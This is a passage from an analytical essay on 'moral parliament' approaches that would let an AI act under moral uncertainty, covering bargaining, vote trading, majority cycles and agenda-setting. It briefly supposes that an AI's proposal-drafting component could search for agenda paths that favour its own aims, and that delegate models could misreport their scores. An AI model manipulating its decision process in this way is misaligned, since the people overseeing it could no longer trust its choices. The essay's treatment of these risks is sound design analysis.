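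The rule removes the motive for the deal, but it is hard to apply. Suppose Steve wants to own and hurt artificial people. Other people's wish to stop him is a preference about Steve that he would not approve of and that does not express concern for his wellbeing. Taken literally, the rule might disregard that wish, even though it is meant to protect his victims. It is also unclear whether the rule protects minds that do not exist yet, whose preferences the AI does not consult. And the rule has no clear meaning in a parliament of theories, because a theory has no wellbeing and much of ethics consists of views about how other people should behave.

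Inaction seems a more promising disagreement point than the random dictator. But if only the AI can stop a spreading plague, doing nothing may be catastrophic on one theory and neither good nor bad on another. The indifferent theory then gains bargaining power just as the hostile one did. Fanatics who think any merciful AI is worse than no AI could also refuse every deal, leaving the AI to do nothing. That would be much safer than a bargain over torture, but it would let a tiny minority veto anything good the AI might do.

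Replacing bargaining with majority rule would remove the minority's leverage and leave it exposed to harm from the majority. Cederborg's follow-up of January 2025, *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, considers an AI that always chooses the option that would beat every other in a head-to-head vote, if there is one. If a united 51% would mildly like to see the other 49% hurt as much as possible, this AI would hurt them. A parliament needs some limit on what its members may do to one another, however it makes decisions.

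### Splitting a budget or tossing a coin

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt compare the Nash solution mainly with a version of maximising expected choiceworthiness that normalises the theories' scores. They imagine James, who can divide a fixed sum between fighting poverty and helping animals. On one moral theory, fighting poverty does far more good per pound, and on another, helping animals does. Both theories count each extra pound given to a cause as doing as much good as the last. Many people in James's position feel drawn to fund both causes. If he maximises expected choiceworthiness, however, he must give everything to one cause unless the two tie.

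The Nash solution lets him split the money. If the disagreement point is each theory's worst outcome and James has 60% credence in the first theory, the product is highest when he gives 60% to poverty work. The product is zero if he gives all the money to either cause, because the other theory gains nothing.

However, tossing a weighted coin for the whole sum is just as good by this formula. A 60% chance that all the money goes to poverty work has the same expected value, on each theory, as a guaranteed 60% share. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split their donations would be equally happy to toss a coin. One could reply that if thousands of donors tossed such coins, the total would be divided in about the right proportions. They answer that this reply uses a rule for moral uncertainty to solve a separate problem of coordination. The reply is weaker still for a superintelligence,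 which may face some decisions only once.

The indifference comes from the kind of risk the formula avoids. Maximising the Nash product is equivalent to maximising the credence-weighted sum of the logarithms of the gains. A logarithm rises ever more slowly, so an option that is fairly good on every theory beats one that is excellent on some and poor on others. But the formula averages each theory's gains over the possible facts before taking the logarithm. Suppose two theories are equally likely, a fair coin will be tossed, and the disagreement point is (0, 0). Option *a* scores (2, 1) if the coin lands heads and (1, 2) if it lands tails, while option *b* scores (2, 1) either way. Option *a* averages 1.5 on both theories, so its product is 1.5. Option *b*'s product is √2, or about 1.41, so *a* wins, although both have the same expected choiceworthiness on a common scale.

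The reasoning that favours *a* may look cautious, but it would also justify a gamble that is, on every theory, a coin toss between paradise and disaster, provided its average value was high enough on each. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt conclude that the Nash solution protects against being wrong about morality but not against bad luck, which they think is undesirable. This is a serious limitation for an agent whose mistakes might be permanent, though an agent that maximised expected choiceworthiness would accept such a gamble too.

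The Nash solution also violates the independence axiom of expected utility theory. Under this axiom, if two options are equally good, mixing each with the same third option in the same proportions should produce equally good mixtures. Let *A* score (1, 0) and *B* score (0, 1), with equal credences and a disagreement point of (0, 0). Both have a product of zero, so they tie. Mixing *A* with itself gives *A*, while mixing *B* with *A* in equal parts gives a coin toss between them, with a product of 0.5. The two mixtures should tie under the axiom, but the Nash solution ranks the coin toss higher. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt do not consider this an objection in itself, since any rule that differs from maximising expected choiceworthiness must violate some axiom of expected utility theory.

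In their 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged bargaining inferior to at least one version of maximising expected choiceworthiness, because of bargaining's attitude to risk and because its result changes when the theories settle several decisions together instead of separately. In bargaining's favour, they found it somewhat more resistant to fanaticism, though they did not decide whether fanaticism is a fault. In the version published in 2024, they leave the comparison open. They still identify the same rival, a structural way of putting the theories on one scale, which does many of the things people hoped a parliament would do.

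### Giving each theory its own share

Kaczmarek and colleagues start from the intuition that James shares with many donors. In their example, Jane is giving away her fortune and torn between a theory that favours deworming pills for distant children and one that favours local soup kitchens. They think she should divide the money in proportion to her credences. Suppose she has 60% credence in the first theory and, according to each theory, the charity it favours is five times as good per dollar as the other. If the two theories' scores are on the same scale, maximising expected choiceworthiness means giving everything to deworming. A 60–40 split would achieve about 91% of the maximum expected choiceworthiness.

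Plant (2022) had already suggested in *Wheeling and dealing* that theories should bargain after receiving resources in proportion to credence. The later paper turns this into Moral Marketplace Theory. Each theory's representative owns a share of the decision-maker's resources and may spend it as she likes. Representatives make a deal only if both prefer it to spending their shares separately. The proportional division therefore replaces the random dictator as the disagreement point, and Jane's charities receive 60% and 40% unless the representatives find a deal they both prefer. With the credence-weighted Nash formula and a disagreement point at which no charity gets anything, the split would be 65–35.

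Proportional spending by itself can be wasteful. In another case, Jane is equally torn between total utilitarianism, which favours creating happy people, and anti-natalism, which holds that creating people harms them. One representative would fund fertility treatment and the other contraception, and the two projects would cancel out. Malaria nets have some value under both theories. Kaczmarek and colleagues assume that spending the whole budget on nets scores 3 under each theory, while spending it all on one theory's preferred project scores 10 under that theory and −10 under the other. Splitting the budget evenly between the two projects scores 0 under both, so the representatives agree to spend everything on nets.

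If credences are instead split 60–40 in favour of total utilitarianism, separate spending scores 2 on that theory and −2 on anti-natalism. The same formula then gives about 12% of the money to fertility treatment and the rest to nets. The utilitarian representative gets more because it has a better fallback.

Some decisions cannot be divided. For example, a runaway trolley will kill two strangers unless Jane pushes George into its path, and she has 10% credence in a theory that tells her to push him. Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest giving each theory a lottery ticket in place of money, with a chance of winning equal to Jane's credence in it. The theories' representatives can agree in advance on what the winner will do, but here they have nothing to trade, so George has a 10% chance of being pushed. The three philosophers disagree about whether this is acceptable. Their alternative is to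 let the representatives bargain as if the lottery were real and then choose the most likely result, which spares George. For indivisible decisions, this alternative is very close to Bostrom's parliament.

Moral Marketplace Theory has the advantage of a recognisable disagreement point, since people who fail to agree often do go on spending their own money. But proportional division is then a starting assumption, and the theory offers no further reason to accept it to someone who doubts that credences should work like property rights.

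Private shares also give hostile theories at least as much leverage as a random dictator does. Suppose a theory with 1% credence would spend its share on hurting people, and each dollar it spent would do 100 times as much harm as a dollar could do good for the other theories. If bargaining fails, the other theories gain 0.99 from their own spending and lose 1 to the hostile theory, for a net result of −0.01. These figures are the same as in Yudkowsky's example.

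The bargaining formula makes matters worse. Kaczmarek and colleagues use Nash's original version, without credences as exponents, and say that the difference is unimportant for their purposes. The credences are equal in all their cases that end in a deal. In the hostile case, the original formula divides the gains from agreement evenly and gives the hostile theory, which has 1% credence, about 51% of the resources. It would also give more to a theory that split into several identical copies, since each copy would count as another bargainer. Using credences as exponents would remove the advantage of copying and cut the hostile theory's share to 2%.

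### What people regard as the best compromise

Arguments about these rules rely heavily on intuitions, usually those of the philosophers who propose the rules. In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) surveyed members of the public in the United States. Participants imagined that a local health department wanted feedback on three proposals, each of which would affect three groups, and chose the "best compromise". The proposals would shorten waiting times or journeys, lengthen lives, or make medical visits cheaper.

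In one scenario, one proposal would save two groups $101 each per visit and the third group $1. Another would save every group $51. Adding the benefits favours the first proposal, by 203 to 153. Multiplying them, as the Nash formula does for groups of equal size, favours the second, by 132,651 to 10,201.

Moore and colleagues generated every distinct scenario of this kind with benefits of 1, 51 or 101. The highest sum and the highest product belonged to different proposals in only 162 of 19,657 scenarios, or 0.8%. With benefits drawn at random from 1 to 101, this happened in about 17%. The main experiment used 18 of the 162 scenarios, each with all four kinds of benefit. Some participants saw only the numbers. Others also saw a bar chart in which the largest area marked the highest sum, a three-dimensional chart in which the largest volume marked the highest product, or both. Each of the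 four conditions had 102 participants.

When the two methods gave different answers, 54% of the choices made without charts matched the product and 17% matched the sum. Random guessing would have matched each a third of the time. With charts, between 67% and 76% of choices matched the product. The highest figure came from people who saw only the chart designed to display the sum, so people did not simply choose the method their chart illustrated.

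Participants who saw no charts may not have understood the task as well. When both methods favoured the same proposal, only 42% of them chose it, compared with 73% of those who saw the area chart. Moore and colleagues see this as a reason to rely more on the results with charts. They also compared the product with a sum that subtracts a penalty for inequality and with a rule that favours the worst-off group. Participants preferred the product's choice to that of the worst-off rule. They also preferred it to the penalised sum's choice at every penalty strength where the two choices differed.

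These results count against assuming that addition is the natural way to reach a compromise, but they offer less support for a Nash bargain between moral theories. The groups were people with equal claims to a public service, whereas a theory with 10% credence has no right to be treated fairly. All the benefits were also gains over the present situation, so no group could make the others worse off by refusing to agree. The experiments did not test the disagreement points that cause problems or, because no proposal involved a lottery, whether people would accept a coin toss as a substitute for sharing.

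## Trading votes across issues

In a vote trade, a delegate gives up her vote on one issue in return for support on another. Bostrom relied on such trades when he predicted that a parliament dominated by egoists would make concessions to its utilitarian minority.

Without trades, two delegates who care deeply can lose to three who barely care. Asking them how much they care would not help, because voters have an incentive to claim that every issue is of paramount importance, as *Equilibria and Group Welfare in Vote Trading Systems* (2024) points out. A delegate who has to trade her own votes for support must decide which issues she is willing to lose. Miller's *Logrolling, Vote Trading, and the Paradox of Voting* traces this defence of vote trading to James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, who argued in 1962 that trades let voters express how strongly they feel and generally lead to better outcomes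 for society.

### Jenny's two choices

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine Jenny, who faces two unrelated choices. She can kill one person or let two die, and she can give $1 million to local homeless people or to work that reduces the risk of human extinction. She splits her credence evenly between total utilitarianism and a common-sense theory. In each cell below, the utilitarian score comes first.

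| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce extinction risk | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| Support homeless people | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

Under utilitarianism, killing one person is only 1 point better than letting two die, while the choice of charity makes a difference of 19 points. Under the common-sense theory, the choice about killing makes a difference of 19 points and the choice of charity makes a difference of 1 point.

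If the parliament settles each choice separately, the Nash formula recommends a coin toss each time, because two equally likely theories disagree about two options. The four packages are then equally likely, so the expected score is 0 on both theories. Jenny also has a one in four chance of killing someone and supporting the homeless, which scores −9 on both. If the parliament settles the choices together, the delegates agree to let the two die and reduce extinction risk, which scores 9 on both.

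Delegates can reach the same deal one vote at a time. Suppose each theory has 50 delegates, who expect Bostrom's imaginary lottery, so that every vote shifts the odds by one percentage point. A utilitarian delegate who switches her vote to letting the two die lowers her own side's score by 0.01 and raises the other side's by 0.19. In return, a common-sense delegate switches her vote to extinction risk, which lowers her side's score by 0.01 and raises the utilitarians' by 0.19. Each swap therefore raises both scores by 0.18, and fifty swaps raise them from 0 to 9.

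A vote trade needs at least two issues. Greaves notes that the Nash approach responds to differences in stakes when the parties bargain over many issues, but not when the agent has only two options.

### The price of a vote

The delegates can trade votes at rates other than one for one. A utilitarian delegate would gain by giving up to 19 votes on killing for one vote on charity, and a common-sense delegate would gain by giving one vote on charity for anything more than one nineteenth of a vote on killing.

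The exchange rate for votes can decide the outcome when one side has more delegates. Suppose there are 90 utilitarian delegates and 10 common-sense ones. If the 10 trade their charity votes one for one, 80 votes for killing remain, and Jenny kills. If they get five votes for each of theirs, only 40 remain, and she lets the two die. The credence-weighted Nash formula, with the lottery as the disagreement point, implies a rate of about two, which leaves about 70 votes for killing. The minority wins on the issue it cares about most only if it gets more than four votes for each of its own. Bostrom's prediction therefore depends on the exchange rate, which his model does not specify.

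Delegates could also misstate how much an issue matters to them to get better terms. In *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, a LessWrong discussion about the details of Bostrom's idea, one participant argued that rational delegates would describe every issue as all-or-nothing, so all trades would be one for one. Jenny's 90 utilitarians, for instance, could pretend that killing matters to them as much as charity does and refuse to give more than one vote for each vote they receive. Another participant replied that since the parliament is imaginary, we can decree that delegates reveal their true scores. He also thought a fixed exchange rate would be a defect, because a delegate whose votes are worth little to others should be able to offer more of them.

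A decree won't make the delegates honest, though, if they are separate models whose reports are the only evidence of what their theories imply.

Competitive pricing works badly for votes. Casella and Macé (2020), in *Does Vote Trading Improve Welfare?*, explain that a vote's value depends on who holds all the others, and that a competitive market for votes has no equilibrium in the standard sense. A participant in the LessWrong discussion similarly argued that under majority voting, every vote is valuable when a single vote could decide the issue, but the price falls to zero as soon as one changes hands. Bostrom's lottery avoids this because every vote always seems to change the odds by the same amount.

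However, the lottery also gives small minorities bargaining power on questions that are already settled. Suppose 95 of 100 delegates want to preserve a rainforest and five want to clear it. The parliament also has to choose between two research programmes, and 55 delegates prefer the first while 45 prefer the second. The 55 all want to preserve the forest, and they value that at 100 points and their preferred programme at 10. Since they believe there is a 5% chance of losing the forest, they would gladly give the five dissenters ten votes on the research programme in return for their votes on the forest. They would expect to lose 1 point and gain 5.

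Their research programme then loses by 55 votes to 45. They get nothing in return, because the option with the most votes always wins and the forest was never in danger. The dissenters could have demanded almost 50 votes before the deal stopped looking worthwhile.

Participants in the LessWrong discussion worried that delegates might give up influence on contested questions to make settled ones safer, and that a delegate who threatened to vote against something important could make the others desperate to trade for her vote. One participant suggested a rule under which a lone opposing vote would have no effect. But this rule would also weaken minorities who oppose the majority for good reasons, and Bostrom introduced the lottery to protect them.

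### How much to settle at once

Session scope is the number of decisions that a parliament settles together. Newberry and Ord present the choice of scope as a dilemma. If the parliament settles decisions one at a time, a theory has the same number of delegates for a trivial decision as for a momentous one, and its delegates cannot concede the trivial decision in return for the momentous one. The agent may then make a series of decisions that every theory ranks below another available series.

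This can happen even without coin tosses. Suppose delegates for three equally likely theories vote separately on three proposals. Each proposal scores 1 on two theories and −3 on the third, and a different theory gets the −3 each time. Every proposal passes by two to one, so each theory ends up with 1 + 1 − 3 = −1. Rejecting all three would have left each theory at 0. If the proposals came as a single package, all the delegates would reject it.

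The problem shrinks as the parliament settles more decisions together. It disappears if the parliament meets only once and plans everything the agent will ever do, but no person could think through all her future decisions at once. It is unclear how much of this a superintelligence could compute. Newberry and Ord recommend a common-sense approach, in which the parliament meets for decisions with significant moral stakes and fairly clear options.

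That is reasonable advice for a person, but an AI would need a more definite rule, and the rule would affect what it did. Jenny certainly lets the two die if her choices are bargained over in the same session, but has a 50% chance of killing someone if they are in separate sessions. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt regard this dependence as a serious fault in the bargaining approach, since any way of dividing choices into sessions seems arbitrary unless one session covers them all.

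Newberry and Ord argue that maximising expected choiceworthiness avoids this problem, provided all the theories agree that the issues are separable. If Jenny's scores are on a common scale, letting the two die and reducing extinction risk each win by 19 to 1, whether she considers the choices together or apart. But the scale must stay the same across decisions. If she gave the theories equal ranges within each choice, a difference of 1 would count as much as a difference of 19, and both choices would be ties. They therefore compare their dilemma to the choice between normalising scores over a few options and over many.

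Theories can't trade votes when only one decision is left. A participant in the LessWrong discussion gave the example of an important choice on someone's deathbed. One theory scores option A as vastly worse than B, while a slightly likelier theory scores A as a tiny bit better. Without a trade, the parliament chooses A.

One suggestion was to have the delegates bargain before they know which decisions will arise. Jenny's delegates could agree to follow the common-sense theory on killing and utilitarianism on charity, even if she will face only one of these choices. The side that conceded might then get nothing in return, so the agreement would have to be binding. Another suggestion was to add dummy proposals that the delegates believe are real, so that a delegate with a lot at stake has something to give up. But whoever wrote the dummy proposals would control how much each side could gain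 by trading.

### When every trade helps the traders

A longer agenda also creates opportunities for trades that hurt people who take no part in them. *The Paradox of Vote Trading* (Riker and Brams 1973) shows that a series of trades can leave everyone worse off even when each trade benefits both parties to it. Its example has six proposals and three voters, who could represent three equally likely theories. A proposal that fails scores 0.

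| Proposal | Theory 1 | Theory 2 | Theory 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | −4 |
| B | 3 | −4 | 2 |
| C | 2 | −4 | 3 |
| D | −4 | 2 | 3 |
| E | −4 | 3 | 2 |
| F | 2 | 3 | −4 |
| Total if all pass | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Without trades, every proposal passes by two votes to one. Suppose Theory 2's delegate gives her vote on A to Theory 3's delegate and gets the vote on B in return. Both proposals then fail. Theory 2 loses the 2 points from A but avoids the −4 from B, for a net gain of 2. Theory 3 also gains 2. Theory 1 loses 6, because its delegate wanted both proposals. Two more trades follow the same pattern.

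| Trade | Proposals that now fail | Theory 1 | Theory 2 | Theory 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Theory 2's vote on A for Theory 3's vote on B | A and B | −4 | 4 | 4 |
| Theory 1's vote on C for Theory 2's vote on D | C and D | −2 | 6 | −2 |
| Theory 3's vote on E for Theory 1's vote on F | E and F | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each trade gives both parties 2 more points than they had before it. But all three theories fall from 2 to 0, because the delegates make each deal without considering how much it harms the third theory. A delegate cannot protect herself by refusing to trade. If Theory 1's delegate had stayed out, she would have had −4 after the first deal.

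The imaginary lottery makes the paradox worse. At first each proposal has a two-thirds chance of passing, and each theory's expected value is 1.33. The three trades reduce that value to 0.67. Under majority rule, no pair of delegates could then gain from another trade, but in a lottery each remaining vote still affects a proposal's chance of passing. Theory 1's delegate can give up her vote on B, where she has 3 at stake, for Theory 2's vote on E, where she has 4, and Theory 2's delegate gains in the same way. After two more such trades, no proposal has any support, and each theory's expected value is 0.

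All three delegates could prevent this by agreeing to cancel their deals. The Nash bargaining solution also avoids the paradox when it covers the whole agenda, since it never chooses a package if another is better according to every theory. The danger comes from private deals between pairs of delegates. An AI's designers could require every delegate's consent to each deal, but then any delegate could demand concessions in return for her consent.

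### Whether trading makes voters better off

Riker and Brams concluded that occasional vote trading is probably good for society, despite the paradox. But in their review of later research, Casella and Macé find that vote trading is typically inefficient, and that it reliably improves on ordinary voting only under strong and unusual assumptions. Casella, Llorente-Saguer and Palfrey note in *Competitive Equilibrium in Markets for Votes* (2012) that buying votes with money also harms third parties, and that whether it leads to better outcomes is still debated.

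Trading votes is no better than ordinary majority voting at finding what most delegates want, provided that every issue is a yes-or-no question and a delegate's view of one does not depend on the others. Under those conditions, if one package of decisions would beat every other in a head-to-head vote, it is the package that majority voting produces without any trades. Trading can help only by moving the result away from the majority's choice when a minority has more at stake, as in Jenny's case with 90 utilitarians.

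Casella and Macé describe a model by Casella and Thomas Palfrey in which groups of any size can trade votes. From any starting point, some sequence of trades leads to a distribution of votes at which no group wants to trade further, and no other outcome is better for everyone. Other sequences may not end there. If only pairs can trade, trading always stops, but it may stop at an outcome like Riker and Brams's.

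Casella and Palfrey also had people trade votes in a laboratory. Trading stopped at a stable distribution of votes more than two thirds of the time. On average, people in each role gained and gave up votes on every proposal as the theory predicted. However, a large fraction of the trades involved votes that could not change any result. Participants tended to collect votes on the proposals they valued most even when they did not need the extra votes, perhaps as a precaution. These experiments support the theory's account of how people trade, but they do not establish that trading benefits them.

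When votes are held one after another and promises are not binding, voters have to trust one another. Casella and Macé report experiments by Fischbacher and Schudy in which participants sometimes voted against their own interests in the hope of later support. Cooperation was partial, and issues early in the sequence passed more often than later ones. An AI's parliament could avoid this by making delegates' promises binding. Otherwise, whoever set the order of the votes could exploit the advantage of early issues.

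Packaging issues together gives the agenda-setter another kind of power. Suppose each of three proposals scores 3 on a different theory and −2 on the other two. Each fails by two votes to one on its own, and a package of all three also fails because it scores −1 on every theory. Casella and Macé describe how an agenda-setter could still pass them by cutting each proposal in half and writing three bills. Each bill combines halves of a different pair of proposals. It scores 0.5 on two theories and −2 on the third, so it passes by two votes to one. All three proposals then take effect, and every theory ends up with −1.

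A long agenda helps the delegates only if they can compare complete outcomes, as in the single session that Newberry and Ord describe. If they vote on one bill at a time, the way someone else has grouped the issues into bills can lead them to a result they would all reject.

Casella and Macé find more promise in letting voters move their own votes between issues without trading with anyone, and report gains over majority rule in both theory and experiments. Suppose each of Jenny's 100 delegates, 50 for each theory, has two votes to divide between her choices. If the utilitarians put all their votes on charity and the common-sense delegates put all theirs on killing, both theories score 9 without any negotiation. But if the utilitarians foresaw this, they would need only one vote to win on charity and could move the other 99 to killing. The method would work less well if the delegates could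 predict one another accurately.

### Delegates with absolute prohibitions

Jenny's common-sense theory treats killing as very bad, but many theories forbid some acts absolutely. A delegate for a theory that absolutely forbids killing could still make the trade in Jenny's case, because the delegates who oppose killing give up votes on charity in exchange for votes against killing.

These delegates may have many votes to trade, because a theory that consists of a few prohibitions ranks all the options it permits equally. Kira's No Pork delegates, for example, do not care whether she eats linguine or curry, so they could offer their votes on that choice in return for votes against pork at another meal.

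It is harder to say whether such a delegate may trade away a vote on the forbidden act itself. Suppose 60 delegates want the agent to tell one useful lie, worth 10 points to them, and ten less useful lies, worth 1 point altogether. The other 40 represent a theory that absolutely forbids lying. If the 40 vote for the most useful lie in return for 40 votes against the other ten, the agent tells one lie instead of eleven. The 60 would also welcome the deal, since they expect to gain 4 points and lose 0.4.

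A participant in the LessWrong discussion pointed out that someone who holds such a theory will not lie even to avoid being forced to tell ten lies later. The theory forbids lying rather than requiring her to minimise the number of lies. A delegate who accepted the deal would therefore be treating the prohibition as a goal of minimising lies. Even if voting for a lie is not itself lying, a delegate who helps to authorise one no longer faithfully represents the theory, because the votes determine what the agent does.

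If the 40 delegates refuse, the agent tells all eleven lies. The other delegates lose a deal they wanted, and ten more people may hear a lie. The theory gives no reason to regret the refusal.

Another participant proposed that delegates with absolute prohibitions should always vote for the option their theory requires and never bargain. The delegates of such a theory would control every decision if they held more than half the seats, and united opponents could always outvote them if they held less than half. The proposal is also stricter than necessary. If Jenny's common-sense delegates refused all trades, both theories would fall from 9 to 0, but the original deal would still go through if they refused only to sell votes on killing.

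Allowing trades on permitted matters creates a different risk if a delegate considers a violation infinitely bad. She would give up all her other votes for any reduction in the chance of a violation. Since the imaginary lottery makes every opposing vote look like a real chance of one, other delegates could gain her votes by proposing forbidden acts and then agreeing to drop them. Bostrom wanted to rule out this kind of blackmail but acknowledged that he had not fully specified it.

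The infinities disappear if the delegates score each complete course of action 1 when it contains no violations and 0 otherwise, as someone suggested in the LessWrong discussion. But a course with one lie then scores the same as a course with a thousand, so once a single lie seemed certain, the delegates who oppose lying would have no reason to vote against another.

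## Why outcomes can be unstable

Whoever sets the order of votes can have as much power as whoever groups issues into bills, because majorities sometimes prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. A slight change in credence can also reverse a majority decision, and an AI that keeps learning will keep changing its credences.

### Majorities that run in a circle

Newberry and Ord illustrate the problem with three equally likely theories and three options.

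| | Theory 1 | Theory 2 | Theory 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | Best | Worst | Second |
| Option B | Second | Best | Worst |
| Option C | Worst | Second | Best |

Suppose two thirds of the delegates prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The majority's preferences then form a cycle, even though every theory ranks the options consistently. This is known as the Condorcet paradox. Bostrom's imaginary lottery does not help when the parliament has only two options, because there is no third option to compromise on and the larger side wins the actual vote.

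Suppose the parliament votes on two of the options, then puts the winner against the third.

| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Final winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | A | A against C | C |
| B against C | B | B against A | A |
| C against A | C | C against B | B |

Whichever option enters last wins, so the person who sets the order chooses the result. Delegates who think ahead would change the result, but the agenda-setter could still get any result she likes by choosing a different order. If A faces B first, for example, delegates can see that A would go on to lose to C, whereas B would beat C. The first vote is therefore a choice between C and B, and B wins.

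An AI that can revise its plans might also cycle through the same options repeatedly. Suppose each theory scores its best option at 2, its second at 1 and its worst at 0, and each change of plan uses up resources worth 0.1 on every theory. One majority would switch from A to C, another from C to B, and another from B back to A, because each switch is a net gain of 0.9 for the theories that support it. The AI is then back at its original plan, which is now worth 0.3 less on every theory because of the resources used.

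Cycles cannot arise if one theory has more than half the seats, since its favourite option beats every other. They also cannot arise if the options lie along a single line and every theory prefers options nearer to its ideal. For example, if the only question is how much of a budget to save for future generations, the amount the middle delegate prefers will beat any other.

Disagreement about what matters is more likely to produce a cycle. MacAskill and colleagues describe Jason, a manager with three job applicants. A is a single mother with no other prospects, B is the best qualified, and C is a young black man from a poor background who has other options. Jason has 30% credence in a virtue theory that ranks them A, B, C; 30% in a view based on qualifications that ranks them B, C, A; and 40% in a consequentialism that ranks them C, A, B. A beats B by 70 to 30, B beats C by 60 to 40, and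 C beats A by 70 to 30. MacAskill and colleagues think Jason should hire C, because the three rankings are rotations of one another and the one Jason finds most likely puts C first.

Cycles seem to be uncommon in real elections. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, 2015) cites a review of 37 empirical studies that reached this conclusion. It also reports simulations with 15 voters in which some option beat all the others 98% of the time when there were three options, but only 59% of the time when there were 50. Moral theories may not disagree the way voters do, but the trend suggests that cycles could be more common when an AI chooses among thousands of plans it has written.

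### McKelvey's theorem

In 1976 the political scientist Richard McKelvey proved that cycles can give an agenda-setter almost unlimited power. In his model, each option is a point in a space with two or more dimensions, such as spending on two different programmes, and voters prefer points nearer to their ideal. Every point loses to some other point in a majority vote unless the voters' ideals are balanced on opposite sides of one central point, which is unusual. Without that balance, an agenda-setter can use a series of majority votes to get from any point to any other, including points far from everybody's ideal.

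Something similar can happen when three equally likely theories divide a budget of 100 and each cares only about its own share. In the table, each proposal faces the one above it.

| | Theory 1 | Theory 2 | Theory 3 | Unspent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 34 | 33 | 33 | 0 |
| First proposal | 45 | 45 | 0 | 10 |
| Second proposal | 60 | 0 | 5 | 35 |
| Third proposal | 0 | 5 | 10 | 85 |

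Each proposal gives two of the three theories more money than they had, so it passes two to one. After three proposals have passed, every theory has less than it started with and 85% of the money is unspent.

Delegates who knew the whole agenda would do better. Those for Theories 1 and 2 would pass the first proposal but reject the second, because they could see that it leads to the third. That avoids most of the waste, although Theory 3 still gets nothing. The theorem shows only that a path exists, and a human chair would find it hard to work out that path and keep control of the agenda along the way. In an AI, the component that drafts proposals might have access to every delegate's exact scores for them, and it could search for a path to whatever outcome its own errors or aims favored.

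### Fanaticism, timidity or a circle

Newberry and Ord argue that intransitivity is closely linked to the parliament's resistance to fanaticism, because each side's seats depend only on credence, not on how much that side has to lose. They call intransitivity "almost a necessary price" of avoiding fanaticism, and rely on an argument the philosopher Nick Beckstead made in 2013 about uncertainty over facts.

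Beckstead's argument starts with a guaranteed benefit, followed by a series of gambles. Each gamble offers a far larger benefit than the option before it, at a slightly lower probability, until the last offers an astronomically large benefit with almost no chance of success. Someone who considers each option better than the one before, and whose preferences are transitive, must prefer the last gamble to the guaranteed benefit. That preference is reckless and corresponds to fanaticism. She can avoid it by refusing one of the steps, however much larger the benefit becomes, which Beckstead calls timidity. Or she can accept every step and still prefer the guaranteed benefit to the last gamble, which makes her preferences intransitive.

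The same structure can arise with moral theories. Suppose an AI has 100 equally likely theories. Option 0 is worth 1 on all of them, and Option 1 is worth 10 on 99 of them and nothing on the other. Each later option is worth ten times as much as the one before it, but on one fewer of the same theories, until Option 98 is worth 10^98 on two theories and nothing on the rest. If indifferent delegates abstain, Option 1 beats Option 0 by 99 to 1, and each later option beats the one before it, with Option 98 beating Option 97 by 2 to 1. But Option 0 beats Option 98 by 98 to 2, so the 99 options form a cycle.

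If the theories share a scale, an AI that maximised expected choiceworthiness would choose Option 98, which has value on only two theories, with a combined credence of 2%. An AI that compared median scores would be timid, ranking Option 49, which has value on 51 theories, above Option 51, which is worth a hundred times as much but has value on only 49.

Newberry and Ord suggest looking for timid approaches to moral uncertainty if we have to avoid fanaticism. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that there is a reasonable way to avoid it. If other people can influence an AI's agenda, timidity at least has the advantage that nobody can exploit it by leading the AI through a series of choices that ends where it began.

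### Small changes that reverse a decision

Majority decisions can also be unstable without a cycle. If two theories favor different options, raising the credence in one theory from 49% to 51% gives that theory all the power. The next table shows how three rules respond when there is also a compromise option. The three options' scores under Theory 1 and Theory 2, on a common scale, are (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7) and (0, 1), and the disagreement point for the Nash solution is (0, 0).

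| Credence in Theory 1 | Majority, voting on pairs | Maximising expected choiceworthiness | Nash solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49% | Theory 2's favourite | Compromise | Compromise |
| 51% | Theory 1's favourite | Compromise | Compromise |
| 69% | Theory 1's favourite | Compromise | Compromise |
| 71% | Theory 1's favourite | Theory 1's favourite | 97% chance of the compromise |

Maximising expected choiceworthiness also produces a jump, at 70%, but it matters less. At 71%, Theory 1's favourite has an expected choiceworthiness of 0.71 and the compromise has 0.70, so an AI that got its credences slightly wrong would lose very little by that standard. Under majority rule, the option chosen at 51% has an expected choiceworthiness of only 0.51, against 0.70 for the compromise. A persuasive argument that moved the AI's credence by two percentage points could therefore do a lot of damage under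 that rule.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that the Nash solution moves gradually towards a theory as credence in it rises. If there are only two options and the disagreement point is each theory's worst outcome, the option favoured by a theory with 51% credence has a 51% chance of being chosen. But only the odds change gradually. The AI will still either build a particular successor AI or not, for example, and people who object to a sudden reversal may not feel much safer with a lottery.

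The list of options can matter as much as the credences. In Abdullah's grant programme, including the proposal to inject rats with random chemicals could change the bargain even though nobody would fund it. Including it can also change his decision if he normalises the scores of his two equally likely theories, all-species and humans-only utilitarianism.

Without the research, the all-species theory's scores run from 10 to 20. If Abdullah rescales each theory's scores to run from 0 to 1, disease eradication gets 0.5 on that theory and 0.9 on the humans-only theory, for a total of 1.4. Cash transfers get 0 and 1, for a total of 1. Including the research, which scores −50 on the all-species theory, widens that theory's range from 10 points to 70 and so shrinks the rescaled differences between the serious proposals.

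| | Total without the rat research | Total with the rat research |
|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers | 1.00 | 1.86 |
| Vegan leaflets | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Disease eradication | 1.40 | 1.83 |
| Rat research | – | 0.00 |

Cash transfers now win. Equalising variance gives the same reversal.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's remedy of leaving out dominated options also works here, but it fails if the example changes slightly. If the research helped humans slightly more than the cash transfers, with a humans-only score of 11 instead of 0, it would stay on the list and cash transfers would win again, by 1.77 to 1.75. Nobody would consider funding the research, because it would still be terrible on the other theory. An agenda-setter could therefore get the outcome she wants by adding a very bad proposal that has one small advantage.

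### When learning moves the seats

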